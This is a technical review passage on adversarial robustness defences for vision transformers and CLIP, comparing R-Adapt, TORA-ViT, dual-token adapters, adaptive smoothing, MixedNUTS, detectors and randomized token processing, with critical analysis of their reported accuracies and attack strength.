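Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, looked inside CLIP models after adversarial fine-tuning with TeCoA or FARE at 4/255. They compared layers by centred kernel alignment (CKA). For one layer, let $K$ be the table of inner products between the representations of every pair of images, let $L$ be the same table for another layer, and let $H$ be a matrix that subtracts averages. Then

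$$\mathrm{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KHKH)\,\mathrm{tr}(LHLH)}},$$

which is close to 1 when the two layers treat the same images as similar. The first block of the fine-tuned models resembled no layer of the original CLIP. The original's first block most resembled the third to sixth blocks of the fine-tuned models, which suggests that they extract edges and textures later.

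Nie and colleagues then built hybrids by replacing parts of the original CLIP with those of a fine-tuned model, from the input upward. On Caltech256 at 4/255, robust accuracy rose from 0% to 55.0% when they used FARE's version of only the layer that turns patches into tokens, and to 80.7% when they also replaced the first attention block. Replacing later layers added little. On Flowers102, which FARE had not trained on, replacing the deeper layers gradually reduced both clean and robust accuracy.

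Two changes stood out in the early layers. The patch layer favoured low frequencies and suppressed fine detail. The first attention block had almost stopped responding to the image. Its output for a plain white image had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with its outputs for 500 random images, compared with 0.37 in the original model.

R-Adapt imitates both changes and freezes every pretrained weight. A Gaussian filter first blurs the image by multiplying each frequency component by $\exp(-D^2/2D_0^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from zero frequency. With the usual $D_0 = 40$, a component at distance 40 keeps 61% of its strength and one at 80 keeps 14%. The method then replaces the output $h$ of the first attention block with

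$$\hat{h} = \alpha A + \beta h,$$

where $A$ is a fixed array called the anchor. It can come from the original CLIP's response to a white image, from a fine-tuned model's response to the same image, or from training on 2,000 attacked images. The first two versions typically use $\beta = 0$, so the block's attention output is the same for every image, and information about the image gets past it only through the residual connection.

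Clean accuracy averaged over 16 datasets was 64% to 67% with R-Adapt, compared with 69.8% for the original CLIP and 49% to 56% for TeCoA, FARE and TGA-ZSR. R-Adapt does not change the deeper layers, so they seem to hold much of what adversarial fine-tuning destroys. TeCoA and FARE lost 20.2 and 13.6 points of clean accuracy, much more than in Xing and colleagues' experiments, probably because the training budget was larger.

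The robust accuracies are harder to believe.

| Model | Clean | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 4/255 | APGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 49.6% | 48.7% | 48.4% | 48.2% |
| FARE | 56.2% | 54.5% | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| R-Adapt, anchor from CLIP | 66.2% | 56.4% | 39.2% | 48.4% |
| R-Adapt, trained anchor | 67.0% | 61.3% | 53.5% | 57.2% |

Weak attacks are the most likely explanation for several of the reported results. Quadrupling the budget hardly affects TeCoA and FARE. For R-Adapt, plain PGD finds more errors than APGD, normally the stronger attack. The averages that Nie and colleagues label AutoAttack match those for APGD alone, though accuracy under a full AutoAttack run could not exceed accuracy under its most successful component. On ImageNet at 4/255, the trained anchor's boundary error is only 2.9 points (66.9% clean and 64.0% robust accuracy). AdvXL's ViT-g, adversarially trained on more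 than a billion images, has a boundary error of 12.9 points at the same budget.

This also weakens the claim about where in the network robustness is located, because the hybrids went through the same kind of test. A new patch layer might prevent an attack from finding the model's errors without removing those errors. The shift in features, the unresponsive first attention block and R-Adapt's clean accuracy do not depend on any attack.

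### Fine-tuning on blur and noise

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on 10,000 altered ImageNet images at a time and found little or no change in accuracy on unaltered ones. The alterations were Gaussian blur and Gaussian noise, at three strengths each. The researchers did not search for the most harmful perturbation, so their result does not show that adversarial fine-tuning, in the sense that applies to every other method here, preserves clean accuracy.

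Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3% but did not help with noise, and fine-tuning on noise did not help with blur. Near the end of the network, the similarity between the representations of an image and its blurred copy was nearly the same before and after fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues did not test worst-case perturbations, so the unchanged clean accuracy they report is not evidence that a model can gain worst-case robustness without losing clean accuracy.

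## Defences that keep the original boundary or combine two models

Adversarial training overwrites the weights that made a model accurate. Some defences keep those weights unchanged and add other components, such as small modules inside the network, a second classifier, or a detector that rejects suspicious images. R-Adapt, for example, froze all of CLIP's pretrained weights.

Any such defence must change the original decision boundary somewhere. For almost every image, changing the pixels by a few brightness steps can make an undefended ViT give a wrong answer, and any system that gives the same answers is just as easy to attack. At best, the added component changes the answers on attacked images and keeps them the same on ordinary ones. In the separated island example, that would mean widening the island instead of removing it.

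### Two adapters in a frozen ViT

*Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy of Vision Transformers* (Li and Xu, 2023) introduces TORA-ViT, which adds two adapters to each block of a pretrained ViT. One adapter learns features that help on clean images, and the other learns features that remain useful under attack. A fusion module then weights the two sets of features for each pair of tokens.

Let $z$ be the output of a frozen block, and let $a$ and $r$ be what the accuracy and robustness adapters make of it. The fusion module compares $z$ with both:

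$$s_A = (zW_Q)(aW_K)^\top, \qquad s_R = (zW_Q)(rW_K)^\top$$

Ordinary attention would apply the softmax across tokens. TORA-ViT applies it across the two adapters, entry by entry:

$$w_A = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_R}}, \qquad w_R = 1 - w_A$$

If an entry is 2 in $s_A$ and 1 in $s_R$, for example, the accuracy adapter gets a weight of 0.73 and the robustness adapter 0.27. The block's new output is

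$$h = z + \mathrm{LN}\big(w_A^\top aW_V + w_R^\top rW_V\big).$$

The next frozen block receives $h$ instead of $z$, so from the second block on, the pretrained weights process different inputs. The model also adds two class tokens, one per adapter, each with its own output layer, and averages their predictions. TORA-ViT therefore has a new boundary, even though no pretrained weight has changed.

Training has two phases. For six epochs, the program alternates between training the accuracy adapter on clean images and the robustness adapter on attacked ones, and updates the fusion module each time. It then freezes both adapters and trains only the fusion module for three more epochs on

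$$\lambda L_{rob} + (1-\lambda) L_{acc},$$

so a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on attacked images. The training attack is single-step FGSM with a budget of 1/255.

The next table gives ImageNet accuracies. Those for the two smaller models come from *Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy of Vision Transformers (Supplementary Material)*.

| Model | λ | Clean | FGSM, 1/255 | Five-step PGD, 1/255 |
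|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti/16 | 0.1 | 82.1% | 38.5% | 13.8% |
| ViT-Ti/16 | 0.5 | 80.9% | 44.4% | 29.5% |
| ViT-Ti/16 | 0.9 | 77.5% | 63.3% | 47.9% |
| ViT-S/16 | 0.1 | 83.6% | 48.1% | 22.5% |
| ViT-S/16 | 0.5 | 82.1% | 54.2% | 37.8% |
| ViT-S/16 | 0.9 | 78.6% | 73.3% | 56.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.1 | 84.1% | 48.4% | 23.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.5 | 83.7% | 54.7% | 38.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.9 | 80.3% | 74.2% | 57.5% |

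Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.9 adds about 34 points under PGD at every size and lowers clean accuracy by 4 to 5 points. The loss of clean accuracy is uneven across this range. In ViT-B, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.3 adds 10.6 points under PGD and lowers clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 13.0 points and lowers clean accuracy by 2.6.

These figures look much better than any in the earlier sections, mainly because the test was mild. The budget of 1/255 is a quarter of the usual one for ImageNet, PGD ran for only five steps, and Li and Xu did not run AutoAttack. Under the same test, undefended Swin-B and PiT-B, another ViT variant, keep 21.3% and 23.7% accuracy respectively. TORA-ViT-B at $\lambda = 0.1$ is therefore no more robust than some undefended models. In Shao and colleagues' tests, AutoAttack left an undefended ViT-B/16 with 5.4% accuracy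 at a slightly smaller budget, so a stronger attack would probably lower TORA-ViT's figures considerably too.

The attacks were white-box, meaning the attacker could use the model's gradients, but none specifically targeted the fusion module. An attacker who knew the design might try to push the weights towards the accuracy adapter, whose features are easier to corrupt.

It is also hard to tell how much the defence lowers clean accuracy. When Li and Xu trained only a new output layer on the frozen ViT-B, with $\lambda = 0.1$, clean accuracy was 80.2%. With the adapters and the fusion module it was 84.1%, so the extra parts improve the model on clean images too. A fair baseline would have the same parts trained on clean images alone. The missing baseline matters most for ViT-Ti, whose clean accuracy of 82.1% is nearly 18 points above that of the best undefended ViT-Ti in Herrmann and colleagues'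 experiments. Different pretraining may explain some of the gap.

Having two adapters seems to help. With a single adapter and $\lambda = 0.9$, ViT-B reached only 72.3% clean accuracy and 30.1% under PGD. But that model had 88.3 million parameters and TORA-ViT-B has 111.2 million, so some of the improvement may come from the extra parameters. AdapterFusion, an older way of combining two adapters, has as many parameters as TORA-ViT and scored 79.5% clean and 55.3% under PGD. Compared with AdapterFusion, the new softmax adds only about one point of clean accuracy and two points under PGD.

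### One ViT with two modes

Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, also use separate parameters for clean and attacked images, but they don't freeze anything. They train one ViT-B/16 from scratch on both kinds of image. Nearly all the parameters, $\psi$, are shared, and a small set $\phi$ comes in two versions:

$$\alpha\, L\big(f(x;\, \psi, \phi_{clean}), y\big) + (1-\alpha) \max_{\delta \in S} L\big(f(x+\delta;\, \psi, \phi_{adv}), y\big)$$

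The smallest version of $\phi$ tested is the class token, which has 768 parameters in a model of 86 million. In this ViT, the output layer uses only the average of the patch tokens, so the class token can influence the prediction only through attention, by changing how the model processes the patches. Swapping between two class tokens switches the whole network between a clean mode and a robust mode.

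The next table shows ImageNet results, with robust accuracy under 40-step PGD at 4/255.

| Training | Mode | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | – | 82.64% | 0% |
| Attacked images only | – | 76.88% | 56.19% |
| Both, everything shared | – | 82.37% | 0% |
| Both, two class tokens | Clean | 83.56% | 0.01% |
| Both, two class tokens | Robust | 77.69% | 49.87% |

Training on both kinds of image produced no robustness without separate tokens. Adding them let the same weights support two very different boundaries. Rebuffi and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for why so few extra parameters make such a difference.

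Putting slightly more weight on attacked images ($\alpha = 0.4$) improved both modes. The clean mode then classified 83.76% of unaltered images correctly, and the robust mode 52.19% of attacked ones, but no single classifier achieves both figures. In robust mode, accuracy on unaltered images is 78.25%, 5.5 points lower than in clean mode. Under AutoAttack combined with a second strong attack, the robust mode's accuracy is 49.55%, compared with 54.15% for a model trained only on attacked images.

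Co-training does improve the clean mode, which scores 1.1 points higher than a model trained ordinarily. As in Herrmann and colleagues' experiments, the attacked images act as data augmentation.

Someone still has to choose the mode before knowing whether an image has been attacked. To avoid this choice, Rebuffi and colleagues blend the two tokens, which gives a single classifier between the two modes. An equal blend has 81.49% clean accuracy, and giving the robust token more weight gradually lowers clean accuracy and raises robustness. Running both modes and averaging their probabilities gives a better trade-off but takes twice the computation.

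Blending works only because the modes share their other weights. Averaging all the weights of two separately trained ViTs, one accurate and one robust, reduced clean accuracy to 0.14%, about chance for 1,000 classes.

When they generated the training attacks with a single step, as Li and Xu did for TORA-ViT, the robust mode ended with 0.00% robust accuracy. TORA-ViT evidently avoided a complete collapse, since it remains robust to five-step PGD, and its smaller perturbation budget makes a collapse less likely. But its ViT-B at $\lambda = 0.9$ scores 17 points higher under FGSM, the attack it trained on, than under PGD.

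### Mixing the outputs of two classifiers

Averaging two models' probabilities also works when the models share nothing. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, combine an accurate, undefended classifier $g$ with a robust one $h$. If $\sigma$ turns scores into probabilities, the mixed probability of class $i$ is

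$$(1-\alpha)\,\sigma(g(x))_i + \alpha\,\sigma(h(x))_i.$$

Both classifiers are CNNs in the main experiments, but the formula works for any architecture.

An attacker can make $g$ completely certain of a wrong class. In that worst case, $g$ adds $1-\alpha$ to the wrong class and nothing to the right one. The mixture is still correct if $h$ gives the right class a large enough lead over every other class. Writing $m$ for this lead, the condition is

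$$\alpha m \ge 1-\alpha, \qquad\text{or}\qquad m \ge \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

Since a lead in probability can't exceed 1, $\alpha$ must be at least one half. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the robust model needs a lead of 0.67.

Suppose the robust model misclassifies a clean photograph of a cat, giving "dog" a probability of 0.5 and "cat" 0.3, while the accurate model gives "cat" 0.98 and "dog" 0.01. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the mixture gives "cat" 0.57 and "dog" 0.30, so the accurate model corrects the mistake. Now suppose an attacker makes the accurate model give "dog" a probability of 1, while the robust model gives "cat" 0.85 and "dog" 0.05. The mixture still classifies the image correctly, with 0.51 for "cat" and 0.43 for "dog".

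Combining a robust model with an undefended one works when the robust model is more confident in its correct answers under attack than in its mistakes on clean images. For an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the average confidence margin was 0.77 on images it classified correctly under AutoAttack and 0.43 on clean images it got wrong. The medians were 0.93 and 0.38. The undefended model tended to show the opposite pattern, with near-total confidence in its wrong answers under attack.

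The mixture has its own decision boundary. Where the robust model's lead is above the threshold, the mixture makes the same prediction as the robust model. The accurate model can change the prediction only in a band around the robust model's boundary, where the lead is small. Accuracy improves on clean images in that band, because the accurate model is usually right about them. But the mixture can misclassify attacked images in the band that the robust model alone would classify correctly.

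Mahmood and colleagues' ensemble of a ViT and a CNN lost almost half of its average robust accuracy once they weighted the attack properly. Neither model was robust on its own, so the ensemble had no other protection.

### Letting a network choose the mixture

A fixed $\alpha$ gives the two classifiers the same weights on clean and attacked images. Adaptive smoothing adds a third network that takes features from both classifiers and chooses $\alpha$ for each image. Bai and colleagues prove that, on separated data, some choice of $\alpha$ makes the mixture right whenever either classifier is right. Like Yang and colleagues' nearest-class rule, this result shows only that a solution exists, because the choice of $\alpha$ in the proof depends on the true label.

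The mixing network is also a new target. An attacker who can make it choose a small $\alpha$ has only the undefended classifier left to fool. Bai and colleagues therefore trained it against attacks of increasing strength and tested each version against all of them. On CIFAR-100, with the budget at 8/255, the undefended classifier had 91.38% clean accuracy, and the robust one had 69.17% clean accuracy and 36.98% under AutoAttack. The mixtures scored as follows, in per cent:

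| Attack used to train the mixing network | Clean | PGD, mixing network hidden | PGD, full access | AutoAttack | AutoAttack that also targets the mixing network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, mixing network hidden | 83.99 | 40.04 | 30.59 | 23.54 | 23.78 |
| PGD, full access | 83.96 | 39.80 | 34.48 | 26.37 | 26.17 |
| Auto-PGD, full access | 80.90 | 39.26 | 38.92 | 32.94 | 32.80 |

Compared with the robust classifier alone, the first version gains almost 15 points of clean accuracy. It loses less than one point of robustness against the attack it trained on, but more than 13 points against AutoAttack. The third version gives up 3 points of clean accuracy but resists AutoAttack much better.

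Bai and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the defence, whereas Li and Xu did this only with weak attacks. But the specially designed attack in the last column is hardly stronger than ordinary AutoAttack, and in the first row it is slightly weaker, so there may be better ways to mislead the mixing network.

RobustBench lists two versions of adaptive smoothing on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, each built on a WRN-70-16 that is also ranked on its own. The table uses the lowest robust accuracy known for each entry, and its last column is calculated from the other two. MixedNUTS is a later method from the group behind adaptive smoothing, and XCiT-L12 is Debenedetti and colleagues' ViT variant.

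| System | Clean | Robust | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16, older | 69.15% | 36.88% | 32.27% |
| The same, with adaptive smoothing | 80.18% | 35.15% | 45.03% |
| WRN-70-16, with 50M generated images | 75.22% | 42.66% | 32.56% |
| The same, with adaptive smoothing | 85.21% | 38.72% | 46.49% |
| The same, with MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% | 41.28% |
| XCiT-L12 | 70.76% | 35.08% | 35.68% |

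The first mixture gains 11.0 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.7 points of robust accuracy. It is about as robust as XCiT-L12, and its clean accuracy is more than nine points higher. The comparison is uneven because the mixture runs three networks and its accurate model was trained on ImageNet-21k.

Boundary error rises by 12.8 points, slightly more than natural error falls. On balance, the images that the mixture recovers are classified correctly only when they are not attacked, as with HAT. This can still be useful, because most images a classifier sees in practice are not attacked.

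### Three parameters instead of a network

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, do without the mixing network and return to a fixed $\alpha$. They widen the difference between the robust model's confident and unconfident answers with a formula that has three parameters, $s$, $p$ and $c$. After standardising the robust model's logits, they compute

$$u = \mathrm{GELU}(\text{logit} + c), \qquad \text{new logit} = s\,|u|^p\,\mathrm{sgn}(u).$$

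Most of the effect comes from the power $p$. With $p = 3$ and $s = 1$, values of 2 and 1 become 8 and 1, so a clear lead grows from 1 to 7. Values of 0.6 and 0.5 become 0.22 and 0.13, so a small lead shrinks slightly. The transformation rarely changes the robust model's own predictions, but it does change how much they influence the mixture.

A search over 512 combinations then picks the parameters. On CIFAR-100, a combination must keep the lead above the threshold for at least 98.5% of the attacked images that the robust model gets right. Of the combinations that do, the search picks the one that leaves the fewest wrong answers on clean images with a lead above the threshold. Attacking 1,000 images first takes about an hour on one graphics processor, and the search then takes less than ten seconds on a laptop.

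MixedNUTS gains 7.9 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and loses only 0.9 points of robust accuracy, a better trade-off than adaptive smoothing achieved with the same two classifiers. It rounds the accurate model's output to a single class, which removes that model's gradient and could make the defence look more robust than it is. Its robust accuracy was 41.91% under standard AutoAttack and 41.80% under a version built to get around the rounding.

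In relative terms, the method lowered its robust base model's clean error on ImageNet by 12% and raised the robust error by less than 3%. If the base model was the Swin-L that Wang and colleagues list at 78.9% clean and 59.6% robust accuracy, the resulting accuracies are 81.5% and 58.5%. In that case, mixing also works when the robust model is a Transformer.

### Detectors that reject suspect images

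The mixing network is adapted from a detector, a model that tries to recognise attacked images. A plain detector rejects the images it flags instead of classifying them. *ViTGuard* (2024) hides random patches of an image and reconstructs them with a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in missing patches. It then compares the ViT's attention maps and class token for the original image and the reconstruction, and rejects the image if they differ too much. *Protego* (2025) trains a detector on the information in the token that the ViT uses for prediction.

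Adding a detector leaves the ViT's original decision boundary unchanged. The combined system also has a second boundary, between the images it accepts and those it rejects, so an attacker needs an image that the ViT misclassifies and the detector accepts.

In the separated island example, the original narrow island runs from −5.25 to −4.75, and an attacker can move the class-B images at −5 anywhere between −6 and −4. A perfect detector would reject everything from −6 to −5.25 and from −4.75 to −4. No clean image lies there, so clean accuracy would stay at 100%, and no attack could produce a wrong answer. But the detector would have to locate the images as precisely as a classifier with the wider island does. If it also rejected −5, it would lose the four class-B images, just as if training had removed the island.

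False rejections lower clean accuracy. Mahmood and colleagues' undefended ViT-B/16 has 98.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. If a detector rejected 5% of clean images at random, the system would classify 94.0% of all clean images correctly, about the same as the 93.8% that the ViT scored after mild friendly adversarial training. Such errors lower accuracy less with adaptive smoothing, because a clean image mistaken for an attacked one still gets the robust model's answer, which is often right.

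Detection papers often report the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't show how many clean images a detector rejects. The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. *Protego* reports values above 0.95 for six common attacks. If the scores for clean and attacked images followed normal distributions of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 that rejected 5% of clean images would still miss a quarter of the attacked ones. A detection rate also differs from robust accuracy, because a rejected image hasn't been classified correctly.

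Attackers who know about a detector can try to evade it too. Bai and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner, who attacked a classifier and its detector together as one larger model and brought the detection rate close to zero. *ViTGuard* includes tests against attacks designed to evade it, which makes its results more credible than detection rates for standard attacks alone. Its random masks make the gradient noisy, but an attacker can average the gradient over many masks.

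### Random processing of tokens

Some attackers can't see a model's gradients, so they make a small change to the input, compare the model's scores before and after, and keep the change if it helped. A ViT can disrupt this search by processing its tokens slightly differently each time, for instance by dropping a few at random or adding noise to them.

Suppose a useful change to the image lowers the score gap by 0.01, while random processing moves the gap by about 0.1 from one query to the next. An attacker who compares one query from before the change with one from after it would judge the change correctly only 53% of the time. To be right 95% of the time, the attacker would have to average about 540 queries for each version of the image. Square Attack's limit of 5,000 queries would allow fewer than five such comparisons.

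The loss in clean accuracy can be small, because noise of this size changes the prediction only for images whose score gap is already close to zero. For the same reason, the noise barely moves the boundary. The boundary varies slightly between random draws, but its average stays close to the original, and the adversarial examples remain. An attacker with access to the gradients can find them by averaging the gradient over many draws before each step. Bai and colleagues kept their mixing network deterministic because random defences are hard to evaluate. A test that uses only queries, or only one draw per step, can easily overstate robustness, because the noise can make the attack fail even when the boundary is still close to the image.
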